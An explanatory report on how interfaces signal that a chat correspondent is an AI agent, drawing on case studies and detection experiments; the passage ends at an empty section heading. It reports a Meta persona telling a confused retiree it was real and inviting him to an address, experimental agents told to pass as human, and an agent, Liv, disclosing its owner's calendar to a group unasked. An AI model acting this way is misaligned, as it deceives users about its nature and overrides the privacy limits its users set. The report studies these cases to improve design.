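# Identity cues for AI agents in messaging channels shared with people

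## What tells a reader that a correspondent is a machine

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can send messages and take actions, sometimes without being asked. Agents now appear in the inboxes, contact lists and group chats that people use for friends and colleagues, so readers have to work out whether a person or a machine is writing. The wording of a message may help. For the rest, readers rely on identity cues, meaning anything else in the interface that shows who or what sent the message. These include names, pictures, labels, badges and the place where the chat appears. Designers often choose these one at a time, and the cues can contradict each other.

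### The Big sis Billie case

In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructed a New Jersey case for Reuters from a family's account and a chat transcript. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef, had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chat turned romantic, and the chatbot's messages included an invitation to an apartment in New York, with an address and a door code. On the evening of 25 March 2025 he set off in the dark to catch a train, fell near a university parking lot, and died three days later.

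Wongbandue was cognitively impaired. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, had begun having bouts of confusion, and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

His chat with the persona was at the top of his Messenger inbox, just above his chats with family and friends in Thailand. An agent's placement is where it appears, whether in a separate app or tab, the contact list, the inbox, a group chat or a direct message. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that people have learned to treat direct-message sections as personal, and that putting chatbots there "adds an extra layer of anthropomorphization". Her statement is expert opinion rather than experimental evidence.

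The persona's name combined a woman's name with a family role, and its picture was a stylised image of a dark-haired young woman. An earlier version, launched in 2023 as one of 28 AI characters, had used the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. Meta withdrew those characters within a year but kept a variant of Billie available in Messenger. Anyone who followed the launch would have known that Billie was synthetic. It is unclear how Wongbandue came across the variant (his first message to it was just "T"), and he may have had only what appeared on the screen to tell him what it was.

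The profile had a blue check beside the picture. This was a verification badge, which shows that the platform has confirmed something about the account holder. Meta says its badge means that a profile is authentic. The letters "AI" appeared in smaller type beneath the name as an automation label, which marks an account as run by software. Both marks may have been accurate on Meta's terms, since the profile was Meta's. But users could easily take a check next to a woman's face as confirmation that the woman was real.

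The conversation also began with a notice: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A notice at the start of a chat works only while it is in view. A message mark, which attaches to a single message and shows that software wrote or sent it, would have stayed beside each new text, but Horwitz describes none in this chat.

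The wording of Billie's messages competed with the identity cues. Wongbandue asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, and one reply read "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" His daughter Julie thinks that without that reply he would probably have doubted that anyone was waiting for him. Meta's internal content standards, which Horwitz saw, did not restrict bots from telling users that they were real people.

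One case cannot show which of these things misled him or how often such mistakes happen. He might have gone to the station even if the letters "AI" had been twice the size, and a reader in good health might not have taken the exchange seriously. The case does show that an interface can carry two true disclosures, a label and a notice, and still leave a user convinced that a woman is expecting him. His impairment may not fully explain the mistake. When the family opened his phone the next day, Julie saw at once that Billie was an AI, but Linda, a retired nurse looking at the same chat, had to ask who Billie was, and then what Julie meant.

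### Noticing, remembering and applying

Wongbandue failed to keep track of what he was writing to, or could not. To keep track, a reader has to notice that the correspondent is a machine, remember it later, and apply it to the message at hand. A reader may miss a small label. Once a notice scrolls away, the reader has to rely on memory, perhaps for weeks. Even with the label in plain view, a reader can know that the correspondent is software and still not conclude that there is no apartment.

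The transcript, about a thousand words long, hints that he had at least begun to wonder whether his correspondent was real, because he kept asking. He put the question to the chatbot, which answered wrongly, while the small letters under its name still correctly identified it as a machine. This reading is speculative, since many of his messages were garbled. But designers should expect people in doubt to ask inside the conversation, as they would with a person.

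People can notice and remember that a correspondent is a machine and still not feel that it is one. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that Borges built and then used for two months in WhatsApp and Signal chats. As its builder, Borges knew that Liv was software, but recalls arguing with it by voice message from a ski lift about a calendar clash, and writes, "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." Borges was describing a feeling and did not act on a false belief, but the remark shows that even someone who never forgets that an agent is software may need to keep reminding themselves.

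### Whose account the agent uses

Many cues depend on a decision that comes before any of them, namely what sort of account the agent holds.

The simplest type of account for an agent is a bot account, which the platform issues specifically for software. Because the account is registered as non-human from the start, the platform can label it as automated by default and prevent the agent's owner from removing the label. An agent may instead have a service account like an employee's, which an administrator sets up in the organisation's systems, typically with an address, a staff directory entry and its own permissions. Colleagues then see the agent listed alongside each other. The messaging platform may be unable to distinguish this account from a new recruit's, so any label depends on the administrator remembering to add one.

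An agent can also be a phone contact. Liv has its own number, a picture in the contact list and a place in group chats among Borges's friends. Recipients then do part of the labelling, because they choose the name they save the number under. One member of a group may have stored "Liv (AI)" and another just "Liv".

Finally, an agent can write or send messages under a person's name from that person's own account. In these delegated messages, the photograph, any badge and every other cue on the account correctly identify the account holder but mislead the reader about who composed the message. A label on the account cannot fix this, because the person also types messages from the same account. Only a mark on the individual message can distinguish delegated messages from those the person typed.

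Borges and Gill draw a related distinction between cues inside the chat window and the agent's position in a person's network. They argue that earlier research on humanlike design studied the first kind, such as a displayed name, a typing indicator or an informal style. It largely ignored the second, such as whether the agent has a phone number, shares a group with the user's friends, or persists as a named contact rather than vanishing when a tab closes. They think position now has the decisive effect on how people see the agent, and that the same underlying model can seem a tool in one setting and a social being in another. Their evidence is one builder's diary and twelve interviews with people who encountered the agent, which they treat as a preliminary evaluation, leaving controlled experiments for later. Although their claim about position may be too strong, the distinction is still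 useful to a designer because different people often control the two kinds of cue. A product team designs the chat window, while whoever sets up the agent decides which groups it joins.

### Anthropomorphism and the social actors thesis

Psychologists have offered two accounts of why a name or a place in a contact list might matter to someone who has read the label. The older is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three things determine how strongly people do this. People anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them, when they want to explain or predict its behaviour, and when they want company. Small touches such as eyes or a voice can be enough to meet the first condition, according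 to *Are you looking at me*, a Chicago Booth article on Epley's research. The desire for company is clearly relevant to Wongbandue, whose social life had shrunk after he stopped working. Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he often sat up late writing to friends many time zones away.

The other account is the "computers are social actors" thesis, which Clifford Nass and colleagues put forward in 1994. It holds that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that computers are anything like people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists the classic findings that people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it, and favoured a computer on their own team. They did so while denying that computers warranted social treatment.

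The difference between the two accounts matters for design. If people treat an agent as a person because they believe something false about it, a good label should stop them. If the response is automatic and doesn't depend on belief, a label can correct the belief without changing the behaviour. Nass and colleagues distinguished sharply between the two, describing anthropomorphism as conscious and effortful. Epley's theory makes the distinction less clear, because one of its components is also automatic.

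People speak more kindly of an interviewer when the interviewer asks for their opinion than when a third party does. The founding experiment, by Nass's team, tested whether people show computers the same courtesy. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) followed the original scripts closely. A computer presented each participant with 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, and then marked the answers while praising its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "warm", some on the same computer and others on an identical one in the next room. The program had no name, face or voice, and called itself "this computer", never "I".

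In a 1994 study by Nass's team, with ten people in each group, participants gave a computer an average score of 5.6 when it asked about itself and 4.5 when a computer next door asked about it. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants, and both groups averaged 5.7. Nass's team had also found that answers varied less when the computer asked about itself, which they took as a sign of white lies, but Heyselaar did not find that difference either. The 1994 gap in scores was about one and a half standard deviations. Groups of Heyselaar's size could have missed an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, but were very unlikely to miss one close to the 1994 result.

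Heyselaar notes that the replication used modern computers and tested only politeness, one of many social behaviours in the original programme. She adds that participants used to cloud services may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the first could see what they typed on the second. The result still counts against the universal form of the thesis. Nass and Byron Reeves had claimed that everyone responds this way regardless of experience, which implies that thirty years of familiarity should have made no difference.

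People still respond socially to machines, but in a narrower range of cases, and researchers disagree about which ones. Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as the novelty wears off. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a paper from August 2026, accepts this but still expects the effect for chatbots because they are an emerging technology. By that reasoning, the effect will fade for chatbots too, and for heavy users it may have faded already. Borges and Gill interpret the same result to mean that social responses now require more cues, so a bare text box no longer triggers them, but a name, a picture and a phone number might. The replication is consistent with their view but doesn't support it, because Heyselaar deliberately left out all such cues.

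Studies with richer cues suggest a weaker effect. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, found that a human conversational style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, though its effects were generally smaller than the original's. *One size fits all*, a January 2026 study, found that people did not show robots the consideration they show humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit a robot.

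Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, which gathers 162 studies of people dealing with a partner they believed to be either a human or an artificial agent. The partners performed equally well, so most of the difference in response should come from that belief, although voice and appearance sometimes varied too. People were less generous towards agents, felt less moral concern for them, and attributed less agency and responsibility to them. They trusted both kinds of partner about equally. The thesis therefore holds up fairly well for working with a machine, but poorly for caring about it or holding it responsible. The review covered only healthy adults in one-to-one exchanges, and its literature search ended in February 2024, so it leaves out people in Wongbandue's condition, group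 chats, and most current agents.

### The costs of losing track

Misplaced trust is the most familiar harm of not knowing that a correspondent is a machine, but Zhou's result complicates this. If people trust a known machine about as much as a person, a label alone will not make them wary. People who don't know they are talking to a machine also lose the chance to ask why they should rely on its advice. A friend who gave bad medical advice would at least have to face the patient again. Horwitz reports that Meta's standards allowed a bot to tell someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because no policy required its information to be accurate.

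People may also disclose private matters to an audience they have misjudged. In one of Liv's groups, a friend of Borges asked why Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby son. Borges and Gill read the message as real hurt, though it could have been teasing. Either way, the photo had entered a memory store that belonged to one member of the group and that the mother could neither configure nor inspect. She could have known that Liv was an AI without knowing this. To judge what to share, people need to know both that a correspondent is a machine and where their messages go.

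The remaining harm is a false belief that a person is responsible. A reader who mistakes an agent's message for a colleague's will assume that the colleague has considered the matter and will stand by the answer. This is especially likely with delegated messages, because a promise in one carries the name of someone who may never have read it. The case for clear cues is stronger for responsibility than for trust, since people in Zhou's studies did assign less responsibility to a partner they believed to be artificial.

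## What people can tell from the messages alone

Identity cues would matter much less if people could recognise an agent from its writing. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, tested this in group chats where people and agents looked the same on screen.

### Ten minutes with unlabelled teammates

The researchers recruited adults online and put them in groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two agents. Each group had one of three tasks: ranking items salvaged from a plane crash in winter woods, deciding whether a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger or ten pedestrians, or inventing a film plot about artificial general intelligence. Every participant, human or agent, appeared under a neutral name such as Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

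Each agent was either supportive, encouraging others and seeking agreement, or contrarian, questioning and dissenting. All had instructions to write like ordinary people in a chat and never admit to being software. Their posting times were partly random, so they did not answer instantly or at regular intervals. Participants knew they would work with others online, but not that some might be machines. Afterwards, they said whether they thought each teammate was human or AI, or that they were not sure. The 786 participants made 1,572 judgments.

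| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Person | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

### Separating skill from suspicion

Participants correctly identified 217 of 685 AI agents, a hit rate of 0.317. They also mistook 245 of 887 humans for AI, a false alarm rate of 0.276, so more than half of the teammates they called AI were people. The hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, because someone who suspects everybody will catch every agent.

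Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of skill. It assumes that each teammate strikes the reader as machine-like to some degree. These impressions vary, so impressions of agents form one bell curve and impressions of people form another, and the two may overlap. The reader says "AI" whenever an impression passes some cut-off. Suspicious readers set a low cut-off, so they get more hits and more false alarms, but this doesn't make them any better at telling agents from people. The measure of skill, called sensitivity or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations.

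To calculate it, convert each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. A rate of 0.5 has a z-score of zero, and lower rates have negative scores. The hit rate of 0.317 becomes −0.477 and the false alarm rate of 0.276 becomes −0.594. Then subtract the second from the first:

d′ = −0.477 − (−0.594) = 0.117

Guessing gives a d′ of zero. For a reader who favours neither answer, a d′ of 0.12 means being right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have been guessing or may have had a slight ability. The top of that range corresponds to only about 55% correct.

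Excluding the "not sure" answers, about a sixth of the total, reveals little additional skill. These answers count in the totals but never as hits or false alarms, so without them the hit rate rises to 217 out of 575 (0.377) and the false alarm rate to 245 out of 740 (0.331). The gap between the two rates hardly changes. The z-scores are then −0.312 and −0.437, and d′ is 0.125.

The task made no reliable difference either. Estimates of d′ ranged from −0.02 for the driverless car to 0.22 for the film plot, and all three intervals included zero. In groups of two people and one agent, d′ was 0.02 when the agent was contrarian and −0.07 when it was supportive. Participants did notice the agents' manner, since they trusted supportive agents more than contrarian ones (5.6 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). They also rated agents as slightly less human than people (5.1 against 5.4), so they may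 have sensed a faint difference, but not enough to tell whether a particular teammate was an agent.

### The wrong clues

The messages did contain enough information to tell agents from people. Yan and colleagues measured ten features of each teammate's messages. In groups of two people and one agent, the agents used fewer function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), a wider vocabulary, a more positive tone and more conversational words such as "yeah". A statistical model based on the ten features identified the agent in 95% of 149 such groups, compared with the third expected from guessing. It did just as well without the two features that measured reply times.

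The researchers then used the same features to predict which teammates the participants would call AI. The pseudo-R², which measures how much better a model fits the data than one with no predictors, was 0.692 for true identity and only 0.018 for participants' judgments. Zero would mean no improvement. The models predict different things, so the exact ratio between these figures means little, but the very wide gap suggests that participants made almost no use of the features that distinguished the agents.

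Participants' written reasons show what they relied on instead. "Fast" was the most distinctive word in explanations for calling a teammate AI, whether the teammate was an agent or a person. "Repeating" and "script" were typical of explanations for mistaking a person for AI. Participants suspected quick repliers more often, but reply time did not distinguish agents from people in the mixed groups. They also took a conversational style as a sign of a person, when it was more typical of the agents. "Slang" was among the distinctive words in explanations for judging an agent to be human. The agents had instructions to write casually and seem to have overdone it.

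The statistical model's task was easier than the participants'. The model was trained on labelled examples from a pool of 298 people and 149 agents with similar instructions, whereas participants met one or two agents at most, had a task to finish, and did not know there was anything to detect. Agents with other instructions would probably produce different cues. So although the information was in the text, a person might not be able to learn to use it.

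Knowing more about AI did not measurably help. Among 349 participants with AI literacy scores, the correlation between literacy and d′ was 0.075, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.18. Yan and colleagues also conclude that participants were uniformly poor at detection. Their data cannot settle this because each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to distinguish an expert from a lucky guesser. Such noisy scores would also make any true link with literacy look weaker.

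### Four papers, probably one experiment

In 2025, overlapping teams published three related papers that are easy to mistake for independent confirmation. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reported that participants identified 30.8% of AI teammates and took 27.6% of people for AI. Its demographic table covers 905 people and matches the 2026 paper's table of recruits exactly, down to the number in each age group, region and type of job, so the two papers used the same sample.

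The other two papers probably overlap with it as well. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) found that participants detected 25.5% of supportive agents and 31.6% of contrarian ones in the film-plot task. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) reported 28.8% and 23.7% for the driverless-car task. Both papers describe the same agent set-up and the same 15-person pilot, and their all-human groups contain 90 and 93 people, the same numbers as in *The Social Blindspot* for those tasks. However, both describe their participants as university students, while only 61 of the 905 people in the larger sample gave "student" as their employment status. It is still safest to treat all four papers as one experiment.

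### Social bots and false alarms

Long before agents joined group chats, people worried about unrecognised social bots, automated accounts that post or chat on a social platform. Researchers often used software to count them. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) re-examined hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots using Botometer, a popular detection tool. Most of the accounts undoubtedly belonged to people, and the vast majority of these showed no trace of automation.

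People can mistake a person for a bot for reasons unrelated to automation, such as disliking the account's politics. *Social Bots* (2023), a survey of the field, cites work on how beliefs shape perceptions of Twitter profiles and on how partisans perceive political bots. The chat experiment allows a limited check on whether disagreement alone arouses suspicion. "Disagree" was a distinctive word in explanations for correctly calling an agent AI, but in the mixed groups participants called contrarian agents AI about as often as supportive ones (28% and 27%). These were short discussions among strangers, so the result may not apply to political arguments.

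### Readers who do better

Some people do much better in other settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and agents held timed group discussions and then tried to identify which of the others were human. The people could identify the agents, whose messages were much longer than their own. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the agents in *The Social Blindspot* also wrote longer messages than people did, and participants still missed them. The people in the Turing Hotel knew to look for machines, which probably helped.

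Practice seems to help too. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils playing a live game became more likely over successive rounds to identify the AI player, partly by using information the AI lacked. Friends could similarly mention a shared memory, although this would work less well against an agent that had read the whole group chat. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) found that social media users who interacted more with bots were better at detecting them. This is only a correlation, so something else about these users may explain it.

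The strongest evidence that people can recognise machine writing is in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Paid annotators judged 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. People had written half of the articles, and language models released in 2024 had written the other half to match the same titles. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some of the machine-written articles had been paraphrased or written to evade detection.

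In the first batch of 60 articles, the five experts had an average hit rate of 92.7% and a false alarm rate of 4.0%, which gives a d′ of about 3.2. Four other annotators, who did not use language models for writing, had a hit rate of 56.7% and a false alarm rate of 51.7%, for a d′ of about 0.13. This d′ is almost the same as in the chat experiment, although these annotators were much more inclined to suspect AI, labeling over half of the articles that way. They were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale against 4.4.

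The experts' success is consistent with the finding that AI literacy made no difference. Literacy scores reflect what people know about AI, whereas these annotators had spent a lot of time working with AI-generated text. People with similar experience may well have taken part in the chat experiment, but each participant made only two judgments, which was too few to identify them.

The experts' skill may not carry over to chat, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts. Their experts mentioned vocabulary most often as a clue, but they also noticed repeated sentence patterns, quotations that all sounded alike, and vague, optimistic endings. Short chat messages have little room for any of these. In the chat experiment, each group member sent about ten messages on average, and messages in the driverless-car discussions averaged about 14 words. A participant would therefore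 have seen roughly 130 words from each teammate, mixed in with everyone else's. The experts also had no other task to distract them, and had to write a paragraph explaining each decision. Their near-perfect record was that of a panel of five, whereas someone reading an inbox decides alone.

More text does not always help. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell human discussions from generated ones, and the length of the discussion did not significantly affect their success. With discussions of 16 posts they did little better than chance, possibly because they lost focus. The statistical model in the chat experiment, however, identified agents from small amounts of text. Attention and knowing what to look for may matter as much as the amount of text.

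Informal writing may be a bigger obstacle. One of the five experts caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three batches. With a newer model, o1-pro, this annotator's hit rate fell to 17%, and it fell to zero after the researchers told the model how to avoid the experts' clues. The annotator had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Both are common in chat, and participants in the chat experiment made much the same mistake. Frequent users might still learn to recognise a particular agent's habits, but newcomers to a channel would not have that experience, and a change of model could make it useless.

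### What the interface has to supply

Designers of a messaging channel therefore cannot rely on its members to work out who is a machine. The interface has to show this with a cue that stays the same whatever the agent writes. Readers also need to see the cue without looking for it, because people tend to assume that a correspondent is human. Even when asked directly, participants in the chat experiment answered "human" nearly twice as often as "AI". Agents that do not try to pass as people may be easier to recognise than those in the experiment, but designers should not count on it. If operators conceal their agents, the platform will need other ways to find them.

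The interface also has to keep people from being mistaken for machines. More than a quarter of the judgments about human teammates wrongly identified them as machines, and someone who types quickly or repeats a point has no easy way to prove that they are human. If a channel labels every agent, a missing label is good evidence that the sender is a person, but if it labels only some, readers who rely on the labels may be more likely to mistake the unlabeled agents for people.

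## Choosing where the agent appears

Placement comes first because it determines how much an agent needs other identity cues. People need a label to recognize an agent in a list of friends' chats, but hardly need one if they can reach it only through an app for agents. Designers still have good reasons to move agents closer to people's conversations, where the agents can see more of what is going on and reach people sooner.

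An agent can appear in places ranging from its own app to direct messages that it starts itself. Claims about what each place suggests about a sender are largely inferences from how people already use that place. Direct evidence comes mainly from two 2026 field reports, one on Borges's agent, Liv, and the other on an agent that Google tried out in its own teams.

### Separate apps and tabs

Putting an agent in its own app gives users the strongest cue that it is software. They open the app to use software, and no other people post there, so anything on the screen that they didn't type came from software. The drawback is that the agent has no access to the conversations it might help with, so users have to copy messages into the app and copy the answers back.

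People also have to remember to open a separate app. Borges and Gill compared Liv with a generic chatbot for tracking bills. Borges forwarded the emails to Liv, which sent him a WhatsApp reminder before each due date. The chatbot kept the information but could not contact him between sessions. A separate app can send notifications too, so part of this difference comes from the products themselves rather than where they appear. Still, one of his friends said generic AI tools "all lose because they're not on WhatsApp".

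An agent tab inside the messaging app lets people use agents without leaving the app, and its heading labels everything beneath it. Slack, the workplace chat service, has one under its Tools menu where users can browse for new agents, manage those they have, and resume recent conversations. But the heading doesn't help outside the tab. If an agent's message also appears as a notification on a locked phone, the reader may see only a name and a line of text, just as with a colleague's message.

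In TechRadar's *This is where we start to move beyond the hype cycle*, a Slack representative also argues for the opposite arrangement: "The most natural place to bring agents is right next to the humans." The representative adds that people should be able to use agents without having to think. But some thought may be useful, because the effort of going to a separate place reminds users that they are about to write to an agent.

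### Rows in the chat list

A dedicated chat with an agent appears in the same list as the user's chats with people, but only one person takes part in it. WhatsApp began testing this with a small number of users in September 2026. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents* (2026), a user adds the agent in the app's settings, enters a name, chooses a photo, and receives a key that connects the chat to the service where the agent runs. Each account can have up to five agents, which cannot join group chats and can read only what the user sends them.

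WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents on iOS* (2026) reports that the resulting conversation on an iPhone "looks like any other chat in the app". The person who sees the chat normally chose the agent's name and pasted in the key, so they almost certainly know that it is software. The risk of mistaking the agent for a person is greater when someone else sets it up. If a daughter connects an agent on her father's phone, for example, he would find a name and a photo among his friends without having seen any of the setup steps that showed it was software.

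The person who set up the agent knows it is not a person, but may still expect its chat to be as private as a chat with a friend because the two rows look alike. WhatsApp encrypts chats between people end to end, so only the devices in the conversation can read them. Messages to an agent pass through a Meta service, and the agent's developer can read them. The restrictions on the agent also make it less useful. For example, it cannot help a group choose a restaurant unless the user relays the discussion.

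A pinned contact is more prominent than an ordinary one. When Snapchat opened its chatbot, My AI, to all users in 2023, it pinned the chat above those with their friends, and at first only paying subscribers could remove it. People usually pin the chats that matter most to them, so a platform that pins an agent puts it where a close friend would usually be, without the user choosing to. Pinning also saves people from having to search for the agent. It might help them keep track of which chat is the agent's, because the agent always has the top row, while ordinary rows move as messages arrive. My AI's name also made it hard to mistake for a person.

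An agent set up as an ordinary contact has its own number or account and appears among the user's other contacts. Its location doesn't distinguish it from a person, and neither did Big sis Billie's place in the inbox. But people can call it, forward things to it, or introduce it to someone else in the ways they already know. Borges recalls seeing "Liv" between real people in his contact list and thinking, "oh, she's here now. Among my people."

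Owners may create such contacts because the platform offers no official alternative. 9to5Mac reports that WhatsApp could ban the accounts of people who set up bots to reach their agents, while Telegram welcomed the practice. An official dedicated chat is an improvement even if it looks like any other, because WhatsApp knows that it involves software and could mark it, which may not be true of a chat with an agent that uses an ordinary phone number.

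### The six identity markers

Borges and Gill describe six "identity markers" that they think combine to change how people see an agent. Each involves a design choice with a less personal alternative.

| Marker | Liv's version | Less personal alternative | Cost of Liv's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | A human first name | A product name or none | People credit the agent with too much |
| Visual identity | A custom portrait in the contact list | A generic icon | Stronger anthropomorphism |
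| Contact presence | Its own phone number | Access only inside an app | A blurred line between tools and people |
| Personality derivation | Humour and style modelled on Borges | A standard house style | The builder's biases |
| Social co-presence | Membership of existing groups | Private chats only | Consequences for people who did not set it up |
| Persistence | Memory across conversations | Memory owned by the user, in private chats | A lasting record of what others say |

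They count four of these as cues from the agent's position in a person's contacts and groups: contact presence, social co-presence, persistence, and the picture in the contact list. The picture also appears in the chat window, so position cues and on-screen cues are not fully separate, and removing it would change both.

They think no single marker is enough, but that together the markers lead users to see the agent as an "entity in my life" rather than a tool. Users then treat it socially, such as by using a personal pronoun for it, feeling a sense of obligation and expecting it to respond as a friend would. Borges thinks group membership did the most to change his own view, because he saw his friends treating Liv as a participant.

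Liv first spoke in a group through his account, with a prefix on his messages. Three days later he bought it a phone number so that it could speak under its own identity. Liv then got a picture because a blank circle looked awkward among contacts who all had faces. He had not planned these steps. Each solved a practical problem, but together they gave the agent most of the outward signs of a friend. A product team could easily do the same without anyone deciding that the agent should look like one.

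The evidence for the framework is thin. Liv was active in nine groups with roughly fifteen to twenty people. Borges analysed about 16,000 messages from six of those groups and his own chat with Liv, including some from before the agent joined. Twelve group members also answered open questions in an online form, and none called Liv "just a tool" without qualification. But Borges coded all the material alone, and the respondents were all his friends and did not include people who had declined to have the agent in their group or had quietly left. He also sells a commercial version of the agent, as the paper discloses. The markers were introduced within weeks of each other, so Borges cannot separate their effects.

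Some of the paper's own evidence counts against treating position as the main factor. It cites Liao and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1,482 posts from a campaign by people mourning the loss of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They had grown attached to a chatbot with no phone number and no place in their groups of friends. In one of Liv's groups, someone summoned Meta AI, the platform's own assistant, and a member told it, "you're excused, please leave", while Liv remained welcome. Both agents were in the same chat, so presence there cannot explain the difference. Borges and Gill accept that their central distinction would be weaker if people spoke of agents as entities just as often when the agents were not in their contacts or groups.

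### Agents as group members

Membership in a group suggests that the sender is a peer who can follow the conversation and answer for what they say. It also exposes the agent to people who had no part in setting it up. One group first responded to Liv with shy silence, and a member of another asked who on earth Liv was. Borges asked each member of a third group individually whether they were comfortable with the agent.

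The friend whose baby photo Liv ignored knew that Liv was an AI and had agreed to its presence when Borges asked her. She still expected Liv to respond to the picture, as she would have expected of a friend in the group, and complained that her son was very cute and already had two little teeth. She was probably not teasing, since she later read and approved the passages that describe her as hurt. A larger label would not have given her any new information, but a more restrained agent might have helped. Liv answered questions, offered opinions and sometimes joined in unasked, and silence from a talkative member is easier to take as a slight.

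Membership also lets an agent bring private information into the group. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv replied that Borges's day looked open apart from a family call at 11 pm. Borges had not authorised it to share that. According to Borges and Gill, OpenAI was more cautious with ChatGPT in group chats, where the chatbot does not use personal memories or create new ones from the conversation. It can still take part, but with less information about its users, it cannot do as much for them.

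The main appeal of putting a work agent in a group is that everyone can see what it is doing. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) describes Slack Code, which puts coding agents in dedicated channels where whole teams can watch, steer and review work that would otherwise happen between one person and one agent.

### Google's Team Agent

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of an agent in workplace groups. Google put Team Agent into more than 20 of its teams, where it produced over 11,000 responses in five months. The agent had a service account, and teams could give it the same access as a human colleague. It answered when someone tagged it and also acted on its own, for instance by filing bugs or scheduling meetings. Every team member signed a consent form before the agent joined.

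The researchers interviewed 17 people, mostly software engineers, from 11 of these teams. They deliberately recruited both people who liked the agent and people who didn't, so the number of complaints doesn't measure how common they were. Four of the 17 had used the agent for only a week. The interviewers worked separately from the agent's developers, although developers co-wrote the paper and reviewed it before publication.

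The agent's presence in the chat could be an advantage. When a technical lead asked for a good design document, the agent found one that a participant had posted a month earlier but had since got lost in the conversation. The lead approved the document. An agent in a separate app could have done this only with access to the same chat history.

Another participant described a "bystander effect". When people posted in a team chat, partly to get help, the agent sometimes responded on its own. The participant said colleagues then stayed silent because "they assume someone is handling it, but really it's the agent". The participant got no useful help from the agent or from colleagues.

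Colleagues presumably knew that the agent was in the channel, because everyone had consented to it. They may have seen some activity in the thread without checking who was behind it, and so failed to apply what they knew to that message. Or they may have recognised the agent and overestimated what it could do. A clearer mark could correct the first mistake but not the second, and one person's account of other people's silence is not enough to establish which mistake they made.

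Emoji reactions caused a related problem. People use them to show they have seen a message or dealt with it, so a reaction from the agent could "muddle the waters", as one participant put it. Qadri and colleagues call for distinct visual markers on actions an AI starts in a chat, and for ways to undo those actions, but they tested neither. To prevent the bystander effect, the markers would have to cover reactions and reply counts as well as messages, because someone skimming a channel may look only at the reactions and counts.

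One participant reported moving sensitive discussions about hiring to a chat without the agent, and another suspected that their team was using its main chat less because of the agent. Several felt watched. Qadri and colleagues point out that Team Agent gathered and stored data in much the same way as the company's email and chat systems, which people used without such concern. They attribute the difference to the agent's active participation and its persona as a colleague. Since the agent had both, the study cannot show how much of the unease came from its placement. The study also relied on people's accounts of their behaviour and did not measure whether they wrote less.

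### Agents that join in without a tag

A group agent may wait until someone calls on it. According to Anthropic, its developer, Claude starts work on a task in Slack when someone tags it, then posts the result in the same conversation. The tag leaves a visible record of who asked for what, so a reader who finds the answer later can see why it is there.

Ando, a workplace messaging service that launched in September 2026, takes the opposite approach. *Cette messagerie veut faire des agents IA de vrais collègues de travail* (Legouge, 2026) describes how its agents have their own identities, join the same channels as people, follow discussions and can step in without anyone addressing them. Such an agent can catch a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But when nobody has tagged the agent, its message does not show what prompted it. In Liv's groups, too, members could not tell whether Borges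 had requested a message, had left a standing instruction, or had nothing to do with it. Labeling the sender as an agent would not show which of these was true.

Agents can be full members of a channel without looking like people. On Raft, a chat service that treats both as members, an agent's post "looks and works the same as a human doing it", according to Raft's *Members*. If nothing else on the screen marks the agent, readers have to identify it from the wording, which hardly helped participants in Yan and colleagues' group chats. Buzz also gives agents the same channels and threads as people, but each agent signs its work with its own cryptographic key. Soapbox's *Buzz made me rethink how teams use agents*, a developer's blog post, says that people in the room can therefore always tell whether a human or an agent is talking. The signature makes this possible, but it helps readers only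 if the interface displays the result.

### Agents that open direct messages

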